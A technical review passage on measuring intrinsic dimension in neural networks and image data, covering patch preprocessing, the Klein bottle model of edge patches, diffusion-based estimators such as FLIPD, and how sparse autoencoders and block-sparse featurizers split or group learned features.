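There is a more serious objection to using nearest-neighbour estimates to compare the layers of one network. Nearly all common layers are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor. (Standard self-attention, used in transformers, is Lipschitz only for bounded inputs.) Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of a set. Yet estimates typically rise through the early layers of image classifiers and language models. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, they rose even when Schulte and Rügamer measured each class of images separately. The estimates therefore cannot be tracking the true dimension across layers.

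This happens because near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts in the early layers of the language models, which changed the ratios between their distances. Multiplying every distance by the same number would have left the ratios alone. For example, adding 1 to distances of 1.0 and 1.3 lowers their ratio from 1.3 to 1.15, and the dimension implied by that one ratio rises from 3.8 to 7.2. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates rise and fall together with the entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly variance spreads over straight directions. They suggest interpreting layer-wise estimates in terms of this entropy, and they propose as a minimum test for future estimators that the estimate should never increase from one layer to the next.

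That test may be too strict for estimates from finite samples. A strip of paper much narrower than the spacing between sampled points gives an estimate near one, although its true dimension is two. If a layer stretches the strip sideways, the estimate rises to two, but the true dimension does not change. The rise is still informative because it shows that a variation once too small to register is now comparable to the distances between points. The estimate is best understood as the number of ways in which the data vary noticeably at the spacing of the sample. Estimates for two sets are comparable only if they use the same sample size, choice of neighbours and normalisation. Even then, a difference between them may reflect how far the network has stretched each direction.

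## Measuring image patches

The estimated dimension of image patches depends on the estimator and on how researchers cut and adjust the patches. Some adjustments remove degrees of freedom, while others preserve the true dimension but change the distances between patches, which changes the estimate.

### From photograph to data point

The first decision is patch size. A 3 by 3 patch can hold little more than an edge, a bar or a gradient, while a larger one may contain a corner or part of an object, so intrinsic dimension tends to rise with patch size. *Image patch analysis of sunspots and active regions* recommends patches no larger than the smallest feature of interest, because larger ones can hide that feature and estimating a high dimension takes more data.

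Colour triples the number of coordinates in a patch but usually doesn't triple the degrees of freedom. A straight edge has four degrees of freedom in grey and eight in colour, because each side needs three values instead of one. Subtracting the mean of each colour channel leaves five, and fixing the overall contrast leaves four. The same steps leave two for a grey edge.

Papers use "mean removal" for two different operations. Lee and colleagues took the logarithm of each pixel and then subtracted the patch's own mean. A change in lighting that multiplies every brightness by the same factor adds the same amount to every logarithm, so the subtraction cancels it and removes one degree of freedom. Thiry and colleagues instead subtracted the average patch of the whole dataset. This shifts every point equally, so differences in brightness between patches remain.

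To normalise contrast, Lee and colleagues added up the squared differences between all 12 pairs of adjacent pixels, took the square root and divided the patch by the result. This removes another degree of freedom, but magnifies the camera noise in a nearly blank patch until it looks like a full-contrast pattern, which raises the estimated dimension. They therefore drew 5,000 patches from each of 4,167 photographs and kept only the 1,000 with the highest contrast per photograph. *From Loops to Klein Bottles* adds that without such a filter, nearly constant patches would dominate the statistics.

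Natural patches vary far more in overall brightness and gentle gradients than in fine detail. Whitening rescales the directions so that they all have about the same variance. Thiry and colleagues did this by multiplying each centred patch by

W = (λI + Σ)^(−1/2),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant (0.001 for one dataset and 0.01 for another). The constant protects against directions that contain almost nothing. With λ at 0.001, a direction with a variance of 0.0001 ends up with a variance of 0.09 instead of 1.

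Since W is invertible, whitening can't change the true dimension. But it usually raises the estimate, because it makes weak directions, whether they contain fine detail or noise, affect distances almost as much as strong ones. *HomID* (2025), a benchmark for dimension estimators, identifies unequal scaling of directions as a neglected cause of failure.

The choice of distance is partly a choice of preprocessing. Straight-line distance between whitened patches equals the Mahalanobis distance between the originals, which divides each difference by the typical spread in its direction. Lee and colleagues used the angle between normalised patches, which ranks neighbours in the same order as straight-line distance and gives nearly the same distance ratios when neighbours are close. None of these distances matches what people see. If a patch of fine stripes shifts by half a stripe cycle, light and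 dark swap places and the new patch is as far as possible from the original, though the two look almost the same to people.

Photographs supply millions of patches, but overlapping patches from the same photograph are nearly identical. In a sample from only a few images, a patch's nearest neighbours may be the same patch shifted by a pixel. This pulls the estimated dimension towards two, the value for patches from a single smooth image. Drawing a few patches from each of many images avoids this problem.

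### Constant, edge-like and two-dimensional patches

An older classification in image processing applies the term "intrinsic dimension" to a single patch. It relies on the fact that any patch is a sum of striped waves, each with its own direction and fineness. The patch's spectrum maps the strength of each wave, with constant brightness at the centre of the map. Krüger and Felsberg, in *A continuous Formulation of intrinsic Dimension* (2003), describe three classes:

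- i0D: the spectrum is concentrated at the centre, so the patch is constant.
- i1D: the spectrum is concentrated on a line through the centre, as it is for an edge, a line or a set of parallel stripes.
- i2D: the spectrum spreads more widely, as it does for corners, junctions, most textures and noise.

Most methods for telling the classes apart amount to computing the structure tensor, a 2 by 2 matrix that averages the products of the horizontal and vertical brightness slopes over the patch. Its larger eigenvalue, λ₁, measures the change in brightness along the direction of greatest change, and the smaller, λ₂, measures the change at right angles to it. Both are zero for a constant patch, only λ₂ is zero for an ideal edge, and both are large for a corner. A common summary of the two is the coherence, (λ₁ − λ₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is undefined for a constant patch.

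Real patches rarely fit one class exactly, so Krüger and Felsberg replaced the classes with a continuous version. Let A be the total amount of variation in the patch and B the part that lies outside the main direction, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Since B cannot exceed A, every patch falls inside a triangle whose corners are the three pure classes. Its position gives three confidences that add up to one:

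c₀ = 1 − A, c₁ = A − B, c₂ = B.

A patch with A = 0.9 and B = 0.2 has a confidence of 0.1 for constant, 0.7 for edge-like and 0.2 for two-dimensional. The researchers prefer confidences to a single label because a faint patch may still show a real edge whose two sides happen to be equally bright.

This scale does not measure the dimension of a set. An ideal edge has the form

f(x, y) = g(x cos α + y sin α − l),

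where g is a step from dark to light, α sets the orientation and l the position. Within one patch, α and l are fixed and brightness depends on a single combination of x and y, so the patch is i1D. Across the set of all edges, α and l both vary, so the set has two dimensions. The first number counts directions across the picture and can never exceed two, while the second counts the ways one edge can differ from another.

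Neither a patch's intrinsic dimension nor the dimension of the set it belongs to can be worked out from the other. Corners are i2D, but the set of normalised corners has four dimensions, two for the position of the tip and one for the angle of each side. Stripes are i1D, but the set of striped patches has many more than two dimensions if the profile g can take any shape.

### A 6 by 6 colour patch

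Thiry and colleagues (2021) measured the dimension of image patches to explain why a simple image classifier worked so well. The classifier compared each patch of an image with a dictionary of randomly chosen whitened patches, recorded only which 40 percent of the dictionary was nearest, and passed local averages of these records to a linear classifier. With 60,000 dictionary patches, it classified 86.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.6 percent when random noise replaced the patches. On ImageNet, doubling the width of both images and patches raised accuracy from 33.2 to 35.9 percent, although each patch then had 432 values. Distances to nearest neighbours should carry little information in so many dimensions, so Thiry and colleagues suspected that the patches occupied far fewer dimensions.

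They first counted the directions needed to account for 95 percent of the variance. As written, their formula adds up standard deviations instead of variances, which gives a higher count than usual. In raw patches, the strongest direction had about 100 times the spread of the weakest on ImageNet and 1,000 times on CIFAR-10, so the count was far below the ambient dimension. Whitening necessarily raised the count. If whitening is complete, all 108 directions of a 6 by 6 colour patch have equal variance, so the count is 103 regardless of what is in the patches. A linear count after whitening therefore reveals very little about them.

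The nonlinear estimate was the ordinary average of local estimates from the Levina–Bickel nearest-neighbour method, with 4,000 neighbours and a dictionary of 16,000 patches. It was much smaller than the ambient dimension for both raw and whitened patches, and it grew more slowly with patch size than the linear count did. Even after whitening, it was only about 10 percent of the ambient dimension, or about 11 for a 6 by 6 colour patch, which has 108 values.

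The estimate of 11 is probably too low. The description doesn't make clear whether the 4,000 neighbours came from the 16,000 patches or from a larger pool. If they came from the 16,000, each neighbourhood covered a quarter of the data, whereas the method assumes a small neighbourhood. With those settings, even a Gaussian cloud that fills all 108 dimensions equally would get an estimate of about 27. Whitening was the only adjustment, so low-contrast patches would have crowded around the centre of the cloud, which lowers the estimate further. Natural patches probably have fewer than 108 effective dimensions, but the experiment can't establish that they have 11.

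### The surface of edges and bars

Studies that keep only the most common high-contrast patches report much lower numbers. Lee and colleagues (2003) normalised 3 by 3 grey patches so that they lie on a seven-dimensional sphere. When they divided the sphere into 17,520 cells, half of the patches fell in cells that made up less than 6 percent of its volume. The density also rose steeply towards the two-dimensional surface formed by ideal edges. The number of evenly scattered points at a small angular distance θ from this surface would grow as θ⁴. The number of patches grew only as θ^1.4, so their density rose roughly as θ^(−2.5) as θ approached zero. However, the half of the patches counted as near the surface lay up to 26 degrees from it, and no point on the sphere is more than about 60 degrees away, so many of these patches resemble an ideal edge only loosely.

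Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008), in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, modelled the densest region of such patches as a two-dimensional surface with the topology of a Klein bottle. They confirmed the shape with persistent homology, a method that links points over a growing range of distances and records which loops and cavities persist. A Klein bottle is a closed surface without an inside or an outside. It arises here from patches whose brightness follows

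c t² + d t, with t = x cos θ + y sin θ and c² + d² = 1.

The angle θ sets the orientation. The balance between c and d sets the profile, which is a bar when d is zero, an edge when c is zero and a mixture in between. Changing θ by a half turn reverses the sign of t, which leaves a bar unchanged but swaps the light and dark sides of an edge. The half turn therefore leads back to the same set of patches, with the sequence of profiles reversed. Without this reversal, the surface would be doughnut-shaped.

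Brightness depends only on t, so every patch on this surface is i1D even though the surface has two dimensions. The surface also includes off-centre edges. For example, a vertical edge one pixel off-centre has the three-pixel profile (1, 1, −2), which is 1.5 times the edge profile (1, 0, −1) plus 0.5 times the bar profile (−1, 2, −1).

*An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* later found circle and Klein bottle structure in 8 by 8 and 9 by 9 patches, so the structure isn't limited to the smallest patches. But these studies select patches first for high contrast and then for high density, so the dimension of two applies only to patches that pass both filters.

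### Textures

Patches of grass, gravel or distant foliage do not lie near a low-dimensional surface. In *Mapping Natural Image Patches by Explicit and Implicit Manifolds*, Shi and Zhu (2007) distinguished such textures from structural patches. Edges, bars, corners and junctions lie on explicit manifolds, where a formula generates each patch from a few parameters. Textures and clutter lie on implicit manifolds, which contain all patches whose statistics have certain values. One such statistic is the typical strength of a patch's horizontal and vertical changes. Fixing a statistic normally removes one dimension, so a 6 by 6 grey patch with five fixed statistics still has 36 − 5 = 31 free dimensions. *Learning explicit and implicit visual manifolds by information projection* (2010) accordingly assigns low dimensions to structural patches and high dimensions to random textures.

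Pope and colleagues, however, cite work that treats textures as low-dimensional. The disagreement is about whether a point represents a texture or a single patch of it. In the example, five numbers specify the texture and 31 more specify the patch. A texture may therefore have a familiar name and a short statistical description while its patches fill most of pixel space.

The boundary between the two kinds depends on viewing distance. A leaf close to the camera gives edges, but a thousand leaves seen from far away form a texture. Shi and Zhu link their two types of manifold through image scaling, because shrinking an image changes how unpredictable its patches are. They also use a different measure of perceived similarity for each type, whereas an ordinary dimension estimate uses the same distance measure for all patches.

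Images of the Sun show a similar contrast between structure and randomness. *Image patch analysis of sunspots and active regions* (2015) combined 3 by 3 patches from white-light images and magnetic maps, giving 18 values per point. The average local dimension was 4.3 inside sunspots, which have clear spatial structure, and 8.0 in the more disordered magnetic areas around them. But dimension did not consistently increase with how complex astronomers judged a sunspot group to be. From the simplest class to the most complex, it rose from 3.9 to 4.5 inside the spots and fell from 8.0 to 7.6 outside them.

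### Whole images

Pope and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of whole photographs at 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. In a second test, they resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels and measured random pairs of classes instead of whole datasets. The ImageNet estimates fell to between 15 and 22. The CIFAR-10 estimates also fell, to between 11 and 18, although those images were already 32 by 32. Lower resolution is therefore not the only cause, and a narrower selection of images also lowers the estimated dimension.

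These numbers look low compared with the estimate for patches. A 32 by 32 image can hold 25 separate 6 by 6 patches, and if each varied independently in 11 ways, the image would have 275 degrees of freedom. Neighbouring patches are far from independent, so the true number should be smaller, but a reduction to 26 or fewer seems too large. More likely, 50,000 images are too few to estimate a high dimension accurately.

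A single dimension may also be the wrong summary for a set of images. Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, tested whether images of one class share a single dimension. They compared the spread of the inverse local nearest-neighbour estimates with the spread expected from random sampling alone. The ratio of observed to expected spread should be about 1 for a smooth manifold, and it was for synthetic ellipsoids. It was well above 1 for every class they tested in six image collections, including handwritten digits.

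They suggest that dimension can vary between images because one object may hide another, an optional detail such as a beard adds degrees of freedom only where it appears, and a distant bus shrinks to a few yellow pixels. In their demonstration, a rectangle and a disc each varied in one way, but 27 percent of the images had a local dimension near one instead of two, for instance because the disc covered the rectangle. Uneven density can also widen the spread of local estimates, so the test doesn't prove that dimension varies in photographs. The same mechanisms should still operate in patches.

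### Local dimension from diffusion models

Since 2022, researchers have also estimated the local dimension of images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by learning to remove noise. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced the approach. Suppose images lie on a d-dimensional surface in a space of D pixel values. Adding noise of size σ to every image spreads them into the D − d directions that lead off the surface, so the density on the surface falls as the noise grows:

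log density ≈ (d − D) log σ + constant.

Adding D to the slope of log density against log σ gives d. For a patch with 108 values, a slope of −97 would imply a dimension of 11. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLIPD, an estimator that calculates this slope from a single trained model without searching for neighbours.

For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, FLIPD gave an average of about 130, far higher than the 7 to 13 from Pope and colleagues. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and calls the nearest-neighbour figures severe underestimates. On a synthetic mixture of sets with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in an 800-dimensional space, FLIPD's average error was 14, much smaller than the gap between its MNIST average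 and the estimates from Pope and colleagues.

The two methods also measure at different scales. Nearest-neighbour estimates depend on the distances between sample points, while a diffusion model can respond to variations as small as the noise it has learned to remove. When Kamkari and colleagues applied FLIPD to the surface of a thin doughnut, it gave two dimensions at low noise and one at high noise, because from a distance the doughnut looks like a ring. A dimension of 130 for handwritten digits may therefore partly reflect tiny differences in stroke edges that hardly affect the distances between separate digits.

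The absolute values are still unreliable. FLIPD's estimates for images changed with the architecture of the diffusion model, and its automatic method of choosing the noise level failed with the networks that generate images best. In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) tested FLIPD on a mixture of curved surfaces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, where 3,072 is the number of values in a small colour image. FLIPD was wrong by 1,241 dimensions on average because small errors in each of the thousands of directions off the surface added up. Osada's method, LHSD, counts the directions in which the log density is nearly flat, and its error was about 5. Its accuracy depends on how well the diffusion model has learned the data, which is hard to check for real photographs.

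The true intrinsic dimension of a photograph is unknown, so researchers often compare estimates with the image's file size as a PNG, which compresses images without loss. Kamkari and colleagues found rank correlations between FLIPD and PNG size of 0.82 to 0.88 on four image collections, compared with −0.01 to 0.41 for local PCA. Cluttered or finely textured images have higher estimates and larger files than plain images with smooth backgrounds. *Energy Matching* (2025) reports even stronger correlations using a related kind of generative model.

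File size can't validate a dimension estimate, though, because it measures something different. PNG compression predicts each pixel from its neighbours. Shuffling every image's pixels in the same way makes these predictions less accurate and the files larger, but leaves the dimension unchanged. Kamkari and colleagues accept that a perfect estimator need not correlate perfectly with PNG size. FLIPD's correlation with PNG size weakened at higher noise levels, and they suggest that its ranking of images then reflects scene content more than fine texture.

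Osada separated local dimension from image detail by comparing training images that a diffusion model had memorised with new images it had generated, choosing groups with similar PNG sizes. The memorised images had much lower local dimensions, and the estimate distinguished the two groups with a score of 99.87 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Two equally detailed images can therefore differ greatly in local dimension, because it depends on which similar images the model assigns high probability.

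*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) proves that a diffusion model's denoising error cannot fall below the local dimension, and proposes using that error to estimate the dimension. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) still considers the dimension of natural images difficult to estimate directly, and uses generated images with a controlled number of inputs, as Pope and colleagues did. Diffusion models trained on images with 10 free inputs produced more realistic results than those trained on images with 100, at every sample size from 1,000 to 10,000.

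These methods may work better on small patches than on photographs. A 6 by 6 colour patch has 108 dimensions, and in Osada's tests with 100 ambient dimensions, LHSD's average error was about 2. A diffusion model trained on whitened patches could therefore provide an independent check on the estimate of 11.

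## Measuring a single learned feature

To estimate the intrinsic dimension of a learned feature, a researcher has to assemble a set of points from the images that activate it, and each choice in doing so can change the estimate. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are a good example because researchers have studied them closely and can test them with artificial curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten such neurons in layer mixed3b and examines one, 3b:379, in detail.

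### From a feature to a set of points

The researcher first chooses a unit, which may be a neuron, a sparse autoencoder direction or a block. A neuron or direction contributes only multiples of one vector, so the researcher has to measure the intrinsic dimension of either the patches that activate it or the whole layer's activations at those patches. A block's contribution can vary along several dimensions, so it is also worth measuring.

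The next step is to collect activating patches over the full range of strengths. InceptionV1 computes activations at a grid of positions, so one image supplies many candidates. Neuron 3b:379 is active in 11 percent of cases, and strong responses are exponentially rarer than weak ones. A random sample would therefore contain almost only weak responses, while the top-activating patches would show only the strongest. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, drew examples at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation, and warned that top examples alone can create an illusion of interpretability.

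A feature responds to different kinds of patches at different strengths. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 3b:379 had responded to them. The strongest responses came from clean curves at the neuron's preferred orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat, interrupted or slightly rotated. Most images with responses near zero contained straight lines or no arc. It is therefore safer to estimate the dimension separately for each interval of response strength before pooling the intervals. Cammarata and colleagues judged how much each interval matters by its share of the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of that output, although strong responses are too rare to be visible in a plain count.

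Each patch should then be cropped to the region that drives the response. Many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, so uncropped images would add variation in hands and numerals and might suggest that the neuron detects clocks. Cammarata and colleagues checked whether it does by using attribution, which multiplies each activation in the previous layer by its weight to find its contribution. The contributions came from the curves in the images.

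Cropping is harder in vision transformers, which exchange information across the whole image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 that are active around an object but not on it, and that stop being active when the object is removed. A crop around the activation would leave out the object that causes it. A researcher can test for this by covering parts of the image and checking whether the response changes.

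The choice between pixels and activations determines which variation is measured. Neuron 3b:379 is largely insensitive to brightness, colour and texture, so the patches that activate it differ in all three, and their dimension in pixel space mostly reflects variation that has little effect on the neuron. The layer's activations may discard some of this variation, but they include every other feature present at the same position. Artificial images avoid both problems. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves that varied only in orientation and radius, and some of these drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) calls a property such as orientation a tuning dimension. Such a test can miss properties that the researcher didn't think to vary.

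If the patches form unrelated clusters, the researcher should measure each cluster separately. The estimate then needs the usual checks for sample size, number of neighbours and duplicates.

The last step is to compare the estimate with controls that use the same number of patches, gathered in the same way. Even a random direction in activation space selects patches that the layer represents similarly, so a low dimension may not be due to the feature. A copy of the network with untrained weights shows how much of the result comes from the architecture, the cropping and the dataset. *Into the Rabbit Hull* applies a similar control to groups of features. The variance of the 100 directions most relevant to a task was spread over fewer dimensions than that of random subsets of the dictionary.

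*Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons to DNN Neurons* (2016) uses shuffled responses as a baseline for whole populations of neurons. It also repeats the estimate, adding 1,000 images each time, and extrapolates to an unlimited number of images.

### Why nine images are too few

People who interpret a feature usually see about nine of its top-activating patches. Once centred, nine points have a linear dimension of at most eight, whatever the feature. TwoNN would have only nine distance ratios. Even if these were independent, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 38 percent of the true dimension, and they are not, because two patches are often each other's nearest neighbour. Nine patches are barely enough to sample a one-dimensional set closely, and a set of three or four dimensions needs 1,000 to 10,000.

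Choosing the patches that activate a neuron most strongly also biases the dimension estimate. A curve neuron responds most strongly near its preferred angle, so orientation hardly varies among its nine strongest patches. Colour, texture and background still vary, so the estimate would reflect properties the neuron ignores rather than the orientation it is tuned to.

A simpler measure needs only a few images. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) took the five images that most strongly activated each unit and calculated the distances between them, using a metric designed to match perceived similarity. This measures the spread of the images, but it can't distinguish a large difference in one property from smaller differences in many.

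### When a unit mixes two patterns

Suppose a polysemantic neuron responds equally often to two unrelated families of patches. Each family fills a flat disc of radius one, and the two discs lie in planes at right angles to each other. In a dense sample, nearly all of a patch's nearest neighbours come from its own family, so the local estimate of intrinsic dimension is 2, the same as for either family alone.

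The linear dimension depends on where the discs lie. If they share a centre, the variance divides equally among four directions, and all the linear measures give 4. If the centres are two units apart along a fifth direction, the variance is 1 along that direction and 1/8 along each of the other four. The 95 percent variance count is then 5, but the participation ratio is 2.1 and the stable rank is 1.5. At ten units apart, the fifth direction holds 98 percent of the variance and the count falls to 1, so the unit looks simpler by this measure even though its two patterns have become more different.

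Reporting both the local estimate and the linear count doesn't solve the problem. The Klein bottle surface of edges and bars has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but its formula, c t² + d t, expands into terms in x, y, x², xy and y², so it spans five linear dimensions. A local estimate of 2 with a linear count of 5 could therefore come from one continuous family or from two unrelated ones.

A test for mixing has to look for it directly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional feature reducible if it can be separated into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. To detect the second case, they compute a mixture index, which is the largest share of active points that fits inside a narrow band:

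M is the largest share of points f, over all choices of v and c, that satisfy |v · f + c| < 0.1 × (root mean square of v · f + c).

The index is about 0.52 for the two discs with a shared centre, because a band can contain the whole of one disc and a sliver of the other, and about 0.08 for one disc alone. Real features are less clear-cut. A circular feature for days of the week in GPT-2, a language model, had an index of 0.475, probably because the days form separate clumps and one band can cover several. Engels and colleagues still consider it a likely irreducible feature, because most other candidates scored higher. The index is therefore better for ranking features than for deciding whether a single feature is irreducible.

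InceptionV1 contains a real example similar to the two discs. Neuron 3b:359, a "double curve" detector, responds to two families of curves with very different orientations, and curves within each family can vary in orientation and radius. Gorton's sparse autoencoder split the neuron mainly into three directions, one for each family and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the mixed direction weakened and the other two grew, which suggests the mixed direction was a flaw in the autoencoder.

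Clustering should separate these families because their orientations are far apart. It would probably fail for neuron 3b:376, which detects boundaries but responds more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split this neuron into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Furry boundaries are also boundaries, so there is no gap between the two sets of patches.

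### How one feature becomes many directions

Each curve neuron responds most strongly at its preferred orientation. As a curve rotates away from that orientation, the neuron's response falls and the next neuron's rises. Together the neurons cover most orientations. Gorton found sparse autoencoder directions that matched the known neurons, and new ones that covered several of the missing orientations. But each direction still covered only a narrow range, so the dictionary split one continuous variable into many separate features.

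The simplest reason for this is geometric. Suppose an autoencoder has to reconstruct points on a circle of radius one, using only one direction at a time. If neighbouring directions are an angle δ apart, the largest error is sin(δ/2). Keeping it below 10 percent requires at least 32 directions. If the autoencoder could use two directions at once, with negative strengths allowed, it would need only two to reconstruct every point exactly.

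Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this argument to a feature that fills a d-dimensional subspace. If at most k directions can be active at once and k is smaller than d, the number of directions needed is at least

N ≥ c (r/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where r is the size of the activation, ε is the permitted error and c is a constant that does not depend on ε. For a four-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies this minimum by eight when one direction can be active, but only by two when two can be. Once four can be active, four directions are enough.

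Splitting can also occur when the autoencoder has no such limit. Many sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the sum of the strengths of their active directions. Two perpendicular directions need strengths of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, to reconstruct a point halfway between them at distance one from the origin. A third direction pointing straight at that point needs a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such extra direction to a perpendicular set lowers the penalised error on average, even though the original set could already reconstruct every point. Their proof does not cover autoencoders that fix the number of active directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that extra directions reduced the loss only slightly on a toy circle. They still worry that an autoencoder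 could use extra directions on a common feature and fail to learn rarer ones.

Dalili and Mahdavi also measured splitting on artificial activations built from known subspaces by counting the directions that made up 90 percent of each feature's reconstruction. For 16-dimensional features, reducing the number of active directions from 64 to 32 raised this count from 32 to 647, and the reconstruction became less accurate. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed near 8.

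*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes artificial mixtures in which a compact set of directions captured each manifold best when about four were active. With many more, redundant directions were active together at each point, which the paper calls dilution. It calls the opposite failure shattering, where different parts of a manifold activate almost entirely different directions.

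If a sparse autoencoder splits a circle into short arcs, each arc has the same intrinsic dimension as the circle, one. But each arc is nearly straight, so its linear dimension is close to one, while the circle's is two. The linear dimension of a feature may therefore depend on how finely the dictionary has divided a manifold.

Engels and colleagues reassemble such features by linking dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and treating each connected group as a candidate. Vectors on opposite sides of a circle can still end up in the same group, because the vectors between them form a chain of links. Reconstructing activations from one group at a time revealed circles of days, months and years in GPT-2. The largest component of each group usually measured the feature's strength, so the complete shape was closer to a cone than a circle.

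The dimension of a collection of dictionary vectors is different from the dimension of a single feature. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report nearest-neighbour estimates for two such collections from GPT-2, 60 for features that respond to a single word and 118 for the rest. The single-word group was much smaller, with a few hundred members, and small samples lower the estimate at such high dimensions.

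Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, avoids some of this splitting by replacing single directions with groups. It keeps the groups that respond most strongly to each input and uses a penalty to shrink unneeded directions within each group. In the language model Mistral-7B, they found 77 ordinary autoencoder directions that responded to month names, compared with eight SASA groups. Twelve of the directions supplied 28 percent of the response to months, while two of the groups supplied 67 percent. Inside the dominant group, the months form a ring in calendar order. Some splitting remains, and the raw counts exaggerate the improvement because a group contains several directions.

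Groups also retained more detail about which member of a family was present. In GPT-2, a classifier using one six-direction group identified the weekday, month or other family member with 86.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.9 percent using up to six directions from the best ordinary autoencoder. However, the groups reconstructed activations slightly less well, and they scored lower when a language model described a unit and predicted its activity from the description (83.2 percent, compared with 86.3 to 88.4). Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group combining several related values is harder to describe in one explanation.

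### Block-sparse featurizers

In *Structuring Sparsity*, published in June 2026, Fel and colleagues apply a similar idea to vision models. Their block-sparse featurizer processes a list of activations x in three steps:

1. An encoder converts x into G blocks of b numbers each, z₁ to z_G.
2. The featurizer keeps the s blocks with the largest norms (the square root of the sum of squares) and sets the others to zero.
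3. A decoder multiplies each remaining block by its own b directions, D_g, and adds the results to reconstruct x.

A block's norm measures how strongly a concept is present, and the proportions among its b numbers give the position within the concept. With b = 1, the method reduces to a sparse autoencoder whose strengths can be negative. Fel and colleagues removed the usual restriction to positive strengths because it would confine each block to one corner of its subspace.

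They tested three versions. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The group-lasso version shrinks every block's norm by a learned threshold and penalizes the sum of the norms, instead of fixing the number of active blocks.

To test whether blocks can recover known shapes, Fel and colleagues added together four sets at a time from a collection of 128. Half were line segments, and the rest were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. A single block accounted for 93 to 97 percent of the variance of the matching set, close to the maximum of 99 percent. The best-fitting directions from an ordinary autoencoder accounted for 53 percent. The test was favourable because the data had no noise and exactly followed the structure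 the method assumes.

For real activations, they trained 288 featurizers on the final layer of DINOv3, which has 768 values for each image patch. Block sizes ranged from 1 to 32, dictionaries from 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. Reconstruction always improved with larger blocks, so it could not indicate the best size. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths, meaning the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

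L = log₂ C(G, s) + bits for the positions + bits for the remaining error + (bits for the dictionary)/N,

where C(G, s) is the number of ways to choose s blocks from G, and N is the number of activations that share the dictionary. Blocks save most in the first term. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block contains four directions, choosing the same 64 directions individually out of 32,768 takes 664 bits. Larger blocks also reduce the remaining error, but they need more bits for the positions.

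Fel and colleagues allowed an error of 20 percent of the variance, because losing that much detail from DINOv3's activations didn't affect image classification or segmentation. Estimating depth required more accurate activations. For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. For the vanilla version, one to three dimensions worked best, so in some settings ordinary directions were as good as any block. The group-lasso version also worked well with larger blocks. With wider dictionaries, smaller blocks worked better, probably because several small blocks can together cover one concept. The differences near the optimum were small, and Fel and colleagues are more confident that moderate blocks generally work best than they are about any exact size.

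Controlled images provide some evidence that blocks correspond to real properties of a scene. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun around them. One block's norm followed how much light reached the object at every height of the sun, and another block followed the shadows, whatever the object was. A norm is a single number, so a single direction might also have tracked the light. The first block adds an internal position, which ordered image regions by how brightly they were lit.

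Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single directions did. But the test fitted a separate direction inside the block for each class, which gave blocks a flexibility that single directions lack.

### How many dimensions a block uses

The average stable rank of DINOv3's blocks levelled off near three. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a summary for the interpretability company Goodfire, that blocks of size 16 rarely exceeded a stable rank of 4. They conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions, and suggest that this may be because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

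The result depends heavily on the choice of stable rank. Fel and colleagues also computed the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances and gives more weight to weak directions. For blocks of size 16, it was about ten dimensions, or 60 to 66 percent of the block size, in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. The two results are compatible because, for example, if one direction holds a third of a block's variance and the other 15 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is 11.5. The average block therefore seems to have a few strong directions, which largely determine the stable rank, and many weaker ones.

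It is also unclear which formula the calculation used. The appendix applies the stable rank to the covariance matrix, which, taken literally, squares the variances before adding them. For variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1, this would give 1.4 instead of 2. If the calculation followed that formula, the usual stable rank of these blocks would be higher than three.

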